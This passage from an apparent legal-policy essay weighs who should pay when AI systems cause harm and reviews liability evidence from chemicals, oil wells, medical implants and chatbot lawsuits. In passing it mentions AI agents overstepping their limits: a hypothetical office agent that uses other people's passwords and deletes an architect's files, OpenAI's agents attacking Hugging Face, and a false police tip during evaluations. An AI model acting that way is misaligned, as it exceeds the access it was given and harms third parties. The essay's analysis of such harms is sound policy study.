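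If the university was careful, the source of the error matters more. Experts could give the patient's symptoms to both the original model and the adapted copy. If both make the same mistake, the fault probably came from the developer. If only the copy does, the university's training probably caused it, but the developer may still have been better placed to prevent it, because developers are more likely than medical schools to know that narrow retraining can cause broad misbehaviour. A warning would have taken little effort, so a developer that gave none should bear part of the loss.

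A developer that has openly released a model's weights cannot correct the copies or see what people do with them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the local company is the clearer defendant, and the American developer's liability is unsettled. The local company can also prevent most errors at the lowest cost, because it can test the chatbot's advice and decide which questions it may answer.

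Before the weights were released, only the developer could have tested the model for dangerous abilities or decided to withhold it. It could also have released the model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave a powerful model to organisations that run critical infrastructure before offering it more widely. If the law considered only who controlled the model at the time of the accident, a developer could escape liability by giving up control. The developer should therefore answer for the decision to release the weights. Ramakrishnan would have courts judge that decision under negligence, because open weights also let outside researchers study a model's safety, and may help people defending computer systems more than those attacking them.

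The simplest arrangement is internal use, where one company trains the model, runs it and benefits from it. OpenAI was in this position when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company has sold nothing, so the seller rule does not apply, and nobody else is as well placed to prevent an accident.

### One defendant or several

Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable. The victim could then collect the full loss from either, and whoever paid could normally seek a contribution from the other. This would help the architect if the bookkeeping firm had little money. But the host is not always the developer. If a cloud company ran an openly released model for its customers, it would be liable, but the developer might not be.

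The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold only frontier developers liable for catastrophes. This gives victims an obvious defendant but gives deployers less reason to be careful.

European proposals have concentrated on operators. The European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, asking the European Commission for a law on claims against operators. Bertolini explains that the proposal distinguished two types. A frontend operator has some control over the risks of using the system and benefits from its use, like the bookkeeping firm. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, like the office agent's developer. A developer that published a model's weights and then did nothing further with them would probably be neither.

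The proposed law would have made operators of systems on a list of high-risk uses strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. Their liability would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or economic loss. Operators of other systems would have been presumed at fault unless they proved that they had taken care. Multiple operators of the same system would have been jointly and severally liable. The Commission did not adopt this plan and later proposed the fault-based directive that it has since withdrawn.

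Bertolini approves of strict operator liability but objects to having several operators. Bertolini gives the example of a man with two artificial arms whose car leaves the road. He may have steered badly or missed a service appointment, the arms may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced them poorly. Joint liability does not solve this problem, because a court must first find each defendant responsible for at least part of the harm. If the law instead made every operator pay regardless of what had gone wrong, they would all buy insurance for the same accidents. If the expected loss were $4,000 a year, three operators might together pay for $12,000 of cover.

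Bertolini would therefore make a single operator pay first and let it sue the others afterwards. This would be simpler for the victim only if it were obvious who the operator is. Bertolini defines the operator as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, which describes both the developer and the bookkeeping firm. The study suggests that legislators could instead refer to "both the provider and the deployer", but that would bring back two defendants. A workable law would have to choose between them, perhaps by making the host pay first.

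Mukherjee and Chang would go further and use strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors, instead of trying to resolve difficult questions of causation, because human and AI contributions can be impossible to separate. Their argument is more persuasive for the driver with artificial arms than for the office agent, whose activity log records each command.

### When everyone else was careful

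*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes dividing liability according to who was careless. If only the robot's operator was careless, the operator pays. If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

The scheme gives each party a reason to prevent accidents in the way it is best able to. Operators and victims take care to avoid bearing the loss, and manufacturers invest in research to reduce the accidents that happen despite this care. Courts can often judge whether an operator ignored an alert, but they have little idea how much research a manufacturer should have done. If the manufacturer has to pay for the remaining accidents, courts don't need to decide this. The manufacturer also has a reason to record how customers use its robots, because it escapes liability if it can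 prove that a customer was careless.

That escape is the scheme's main weakness for AI. If the bookkeeping firm carelessly left a password in an old file, it would bear the whole loss, even though the agent's tendency to use other people's passwords was the greater danger. Guerra and colleagues would still allow ordinary product liability claims over malfunctions, which might fix this where courts treat models as products. Their analysis excludes fully autonomous robots and treats the manufacturer as a single company, so it does not cover how to divide a loss between a developer and a university that retrained its model.

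### How contracts move the cost

Whichever company is liable can try to pass the cost on. If an agent causes one $400,000 loss in 10 million tasks, the developer could recover its expected payments by charging 4 cents more per task. A firm that gives the agent 2,000 tasks a day would pay an extra $29,200 a year. Guerra and colleagues favour such usage fees because the fees discourage customers from overusing a dangerous system. The developer still has reason to make its model safer, since halving the accident rate would let it add only 2 cents per task and undercut its competitors.

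A developer could instead use an indemnity, a contract term that requires the customer to reimburse it for any damages. The bookkeeping firm would then pay nothing in most years but could suddenly owe $400,000. A large bank could absorb that loss or negotiate a better contract. A small firm would probably have to accept the standard terms without being able to tell how safe the model was. An indemnity also gives the developer less reason to fix the model, because its customers pay for the accidents.

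Which party is liable still matters to the victim. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has only $100,000. If the developer is directly liable, the architect receives the full $400,000, and the developer loses the $300,000 that the firm cannot reimburse. If only the firm is liable, the architect receives at most $100,000.

The cost is also harder to shift from deployers to the developer than the other way around. If deployers were liable, thousands of small firms would each have to persuade the developer to cover their losses or make its model safer. Guerra and colleagues consider this a strong reason to start by holding the manufacturer liable.

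Legislators could ban indemnities but let developers raise prices, which would give small deployers a predictable cost instead of a risk of ruin. Careful firms would then pay for the accidents of careless ones unless the developer offered discounts for precautions such as having a person approve deletions. The agent might also become too expensive for some small firms, but if the price reflects the harm the agent does to outsiders, it is partly meant to discourage use.

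### Who pays for the architect's drawings

The table shows who would owe the architect compensation under each scheme, assuming the scheme covers this type of agent and loss, the developer hosts the model, and the architect was not careless.

| Scheme | If the bookkeeping firm was careful | If the firm was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with the seller rule | The firm, unless hosting counts as using the model | The same |
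| Porcaro's joint liability | Either company, for the full amount | The same |
| Developer-only liability | The developer | The developer |
| European Parliament, high-risk system | Either company, up to the cap | The same |
| European Parliament, other system | The developer, unless it proves it was careful | The firm, and also the developer unless it proves it was careful |
| Bertolini's single operator | Whichever company the law designates | The same |
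| Guerra and colleagues | The developer | The firm |

The architect's failure to keep a second copy could change these results. Under Guerra and colleagues' scheme, the architect would receive nothing if a court considered this failure careless and the bookkeeping firm had been careful. That is much harsher than reducing the damages, which would still leave the developer to pay part of them.

For a hosted agent like this one, the cheapest-avoider test favours making the developer pay first and letting it recover part of the money from a careless customer. The developer is best placed to notice and correct the agent's tendency to use other people's passwords, though the bookkeeping firm could most easily have removed the password used in this case. If a court held the firm responsible for a quarter of the loss, the developer would pay the architect $400,000 and could recover $100,000 from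 the firm.

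## What stricter liability did in other dangerous industries

Making developers pay first should lead them to test more, repair faults sooner and sell dangerous systems less widely, but so far the argument for this relies mostly on worked examples. Economists have measured similar effects in older industries, especially chemicals, oil and medical devices. The results support parts of the theory, though most come from industries with many companies and familiar hazards.

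### Chemical spills

Since 1980, the federal Superfund law has made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up America's most contaminated sites. States passed their own laws for the remaining sites, and some chose strict liability while others required proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used these differences between states to study the number of people injured by chemical spills in each one.

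Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with roughly half as many injuries once they accounted for which states were likely to adopt it. In simpler comparisons, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states with negligence, and still about 40 percent more after allowing for lasting differences between states. But states with many past spills and injuries were also more likely to adopt strict liability, so the spills may have led to the laws. To account for this, the economists replaced each state's actual rule with its predicted chance of having strict liability, based on its past spills, industry, politics and other characteristics.

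This result deserves caution because it depends so heavily on one step in the analysis. The prediction relies partly on earlier spills, which probably affect later ones whatever the law is. A simpler check, using only the states with strict liability, found that injuries fell by about 10 percent for every five years the rule had been in force. Some of that fall could be a return to normal after the bad years that had prompted the law. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, a companion study by the same economists, found that the liability rule did not help explain the number of spills of one family of chemicals, halogenated solvents. Together, these findings are some evidence that strict liability prevents accidents, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how many.

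The study also suggests that strict liability changed who did the dangerous work. In states with strict liability, having 1 percent more small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of large manufacturing plants made no difference. In states with negligence rules, having more large plants was associated with more injuries. Alberini and Austin suspect that large companies were passing risky processes to small ones that had little to lose.

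In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. The company illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32.

In the version they published in 2002, Alberini and Austin were more cautious about how common this was. They again found that strict liability reduced spills and that small firms were associated with more spills, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Existing small firms may instead have specialised in riskier work.

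A frontier developer could not easily pass training to a tiny company, because training costs too much, but it could pass on deployment much more easily. A developer worried about medical claims could license its model to a start-up with $50,000 in the bank and let the start-up sell it to clinics. This would protect the developer almost completely if only deployers were liable, but very little if the victim could also sue the developer.

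### Texas makes small drillers post bonds

A 2001 Texas law addressed the problem of companies with little to lose by requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond. The bond guarantees that someone will pay for environmental damage if the operator cannot. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers price each bond according to the operator's ability to pay and its safety record. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

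Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare operators that had to post bonds early with similar ones that had to post them later. The table gives estimates from Boomhower's online appendix of the percentage of operators that left the industry each year, counted from March to February.

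| Year beginning in March | All operators | Smallest fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| 2002 (bonds introduced) | 14.9 | 28.3 | 7.1 |
| 2003 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 4.3 |

Many of the smallest operators left, while the largest were hardly affected. Output from the smallest four-fifths of operators also fell by about 5 percent when the requirement took effect. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

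Environmental harm fell too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the bonds and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter per lease. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. These figures compare Texas before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. But when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, blowouts still fell by 51 percent.

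This is stronger evidence than the study of spills, and it supports the theory that companies take too little care when bankruptcy protects them. Applying it to AI is harder. Four-fifths of the Texas operators had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year, so they were more like the bookkeeping firm that deployed the office agent than like Alphabet. A frontier developer with $5 billion could still be in a small driller's position if it risked causing $200 billion of damage, but no insurer would sell it a bond that large. Insurers could also check operators' safety records, whereas a new model has hardly any record. Finally, blowouts are common enough to count, so the Texas figures are little evidence of whether a bond would prevent a disaster that has never happened.

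Companies can also get rid of a liability by selling the asset that causes it. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study of wells in four states by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman. About 8 percent of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, nonproducing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not been transferred.

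Some of these sales make sense because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. Others may be a way to avoid the cost of plugging the well, typically $20,000 to $180,000. An AI developer could similarly try to avoid liability by transferring an ageing model to a small hosting company just as users were discovering its faults. The developer would have even less reason to hesitate than a driller, since it could keep a copy of the model. Legislators could remove this incentive by keeping the original developer liable for faults that existed before the transfer.

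### Research spending and liability costs

Opponents of strict liability worry that it will deter companies from developing new products. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that the effect on American manufacturers depended on how high their liability costs were. At low and moderate levels, higher costs were associated with more innovation, probably because companies were looking for safer designs. At very high levels, they were associated with less. For a company with average liability costs, those costs raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15 percent.

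The data cover different companies at one time, so they cannot fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between industries. A drug company may have both high liability costs and a large research budget simply because it makes drugs. However, a later study by Galasso and Luo also suggests that liability can encourage innovation. When American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, inventors there patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who faced less risk of a lawsuit presumably had less reason to pay for safer equipment.

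These findings weaken the claim that liability always discourages innovation, but they do not show where frontier AI would fall on Viscusi and Moore's curve. An office agent that occasionally deletes files might be in the range where liability encourages better products, while a model that could disable a power grid might be far past it, where liability discourages innovation.

### The suppliers who left the implant market

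The clearest case of liability discouraging innovation involved suppliers of a general-purpose material. In the 1980s, Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, bought a polymer for them from DuPont. The implants unexpectedly failed in many patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. After seeing these suits, other large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of every kind, including those making heart valves and pacemakers.

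*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate, obvious problems. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American companies also reduced their patenting relative to foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. This suggests that the main cause was a shortage of materials rather than patients' fear of implants.

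DuPont and the other suppliers kept inventing polymers as before, since implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, beginning four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not subtract the value of any injuries the withdrawal prevented.

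They suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones, harm is hard to predict, and start-ups may go bankrupt when it occurs. This is a problem for supporters of developer liability, because a developer that earned $2 million a year from medical start-ups and expected to pay $10 million for their accidents would stop serving them, just as DuPont's competitors abandoned heart valves. The implant cases are also more relevant to unpredictable AI than acid spills are, because the harm from implants surprised people.

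The comparison fits a developer best when a customer's adaptation caused the harm, as with the component makers in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* DuPont could not have made the jaw implants safe by improving its polymer factory, but a developer can retrain its own model. A developer also can't stop supplying all its customers without closing its main business.

Supporters of an exemption also cite the federal vaccine scheme of 1986, which shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over childhood vaccines. Galasso and Luo report that Finkelstein (2004) found that three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. The 1986 scheme was one of the three, but the other two increased demand by recommending a vaccine for infants and paying for older people's flu jabs, so the combined figure does not isolate the effect of protection from lawsuits.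 The scheme also set up a fund to compensate injured children, financed by a tax on each dose. An exemption for AI developers without such a fund would leave people like the architect without compensation.

### What companies do while plaintiffs are suing them

The threat of a lawsuit and an actual lawsuit can have different effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Competitors selling that type of product also slowed down, but by less. Companies continued to introduce other types of device at the usual rate, their patenting did not fall, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended.

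The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were also safer. Fewer of the problems reported with them involved deaths or injuries, and more of the companies' patents concerned safety. For medical devices, at least, lawsuits seem to have delayed new products for a while and made them safer.

The delay might matter more for AI. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and a frontier developer replaces its models every few months, so it would have retired the office agent's model long before a court ruled. The slowdown may also spread further. A company can stop selling one type of hip joint and keep selling pacemakers, but the same AI model may serve accountants, patients and programmers. If a developer delayed the model because of a suit by patients, everyone else would have to wait too.

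Galasso and Luo also describe why a company might delay repairs. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because the rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault varies by state and plaintiffs can sometimes get around it. A developer that followed this advice might leave a known fault in its agent for months, which would be much more dangerous for software running in 10,000 offices than for a device that surgeons implant a few times a week.

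Evidence from medical devices also supports the fear that liability discourages openness. The Food and Drug Administration usually publishes reports of injuries involving these devices, but between 1999 and 2019 it kept reports on about 100 types of device in a separate system that it did not disclose. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits substantially more likely. An AI developer can likewise expect a greater risk of lawsuits if it publishes an account of its agents' misbehaviour. Compulsory reporting would at least prevent developers from gaining an advantage over more open competitors by staying silent.

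### Publicity without damages

Bad publicity may change a company's conduct even if no court orders it to pay damages. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo looked at accidents in which CT scanners gave patients too much radiation. After heavy media coverage, the whole industry produced more inventions, especially ones that reduced radiation. The study shows that publicity about accidents can improve safety, but it did not compare how well publicity and damages deter companies.

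Publicity probably protects outsiders such as the architect less, because they have no business to take elsewhere. Trout likewise argues that market pressure does more to prevent accidents that hurt customers than accidents that hurt outsiders. He also expects a major AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer would then bear only part of the reputational damage its own carelessness caused, so it would have less reason to be careful.

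### Chatbots after the suicide cases

AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits, but it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits influenced the changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. Both changes addressed dangers that the families had complained about.

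The companies were under other pressure at the time. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on such chatbots the following month. When Character.AI announced its restriction, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits had helped produce much of that news, so they may have mattered a great deal without any court awarding damages.

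Developers have also acted without waiting for a lawsuit. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for its evaluations although nobody had sued over the false police tip. Fear of future claims may have contributed, but so may embarrassment, concern about regulators or a wish to prevent harm.

Economists could separate these motives more easily if there were as many frontier developers as the 45 medical-device companies in Galasso and Luo's study. Ramakrishnan counts only a handful, and they all follow the same news and face many of the same regulators. The companies' internal messages might show why they made particular changes, and plaintiffs can demand such records in a lawsuit. Some might have come out at trial in Garcia's case, but the parties settled first.
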